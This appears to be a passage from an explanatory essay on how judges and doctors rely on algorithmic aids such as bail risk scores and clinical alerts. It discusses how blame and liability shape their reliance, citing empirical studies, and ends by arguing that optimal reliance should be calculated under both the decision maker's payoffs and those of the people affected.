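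An aid can change this calculation without changing anyone's beliefs, because a judge who follows a recommendation to release can share the blame if the release goes wrong. If this makes a wrongful release only nine times as bad for her, her threshold rises to 10%, and she starts releasing defendants whose risk is between 5% and 10%. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received lenient recommendations in some cases but not others. The recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and Albright finds the results consistent with judges facing less liability for mistakes. A researcher who saw only the increase might have attributed it to greater trust in the algorithm.

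Doctors may face a similar conflict. A doctor who overrides an alert leaves a record that could count against her if the patient comes to harm, but few people would notice if she followed a needless alert and the patient recovered a little more slowly. Fear of blame would then lead her to follow too many alerts. Override rates of around 90% suggest that this fear often influences doctors less than the time alerts take, but it could still matter for the most serious alerts. Software suppliers may also have a reason to issue too many alerts, if people blame them for a missing warning but not for many useless ones.

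A researcher needs a judge's own payoffs, including blame and effort, to predict or explain what the judge does, but needs the payoffs to defendants and the public to find out whether they are well served. Angelova and colleagues used bail judges' legal objective, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, they still found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

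Judges may have several aims in sentencing, and a risk score addresses only one of them. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. Sentencing records alone cannot show whether a judge who gives a high-risk teenager a short sentence misread the score or thinks that young people deserve less punishment.

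Calculating optimal reliance twice, once with the decision maker's payoffs and once with those of the people affected, helps to show what might change her behaviour. If her reliance is not optimal even under her own payoffs, better information or training could help. If it is optimal under her payoffs but not under theirs, training is unlikely to help, because she already understands the aid and has good reason to act as she does. The court or hospital would instead have to change what she is blamed for.
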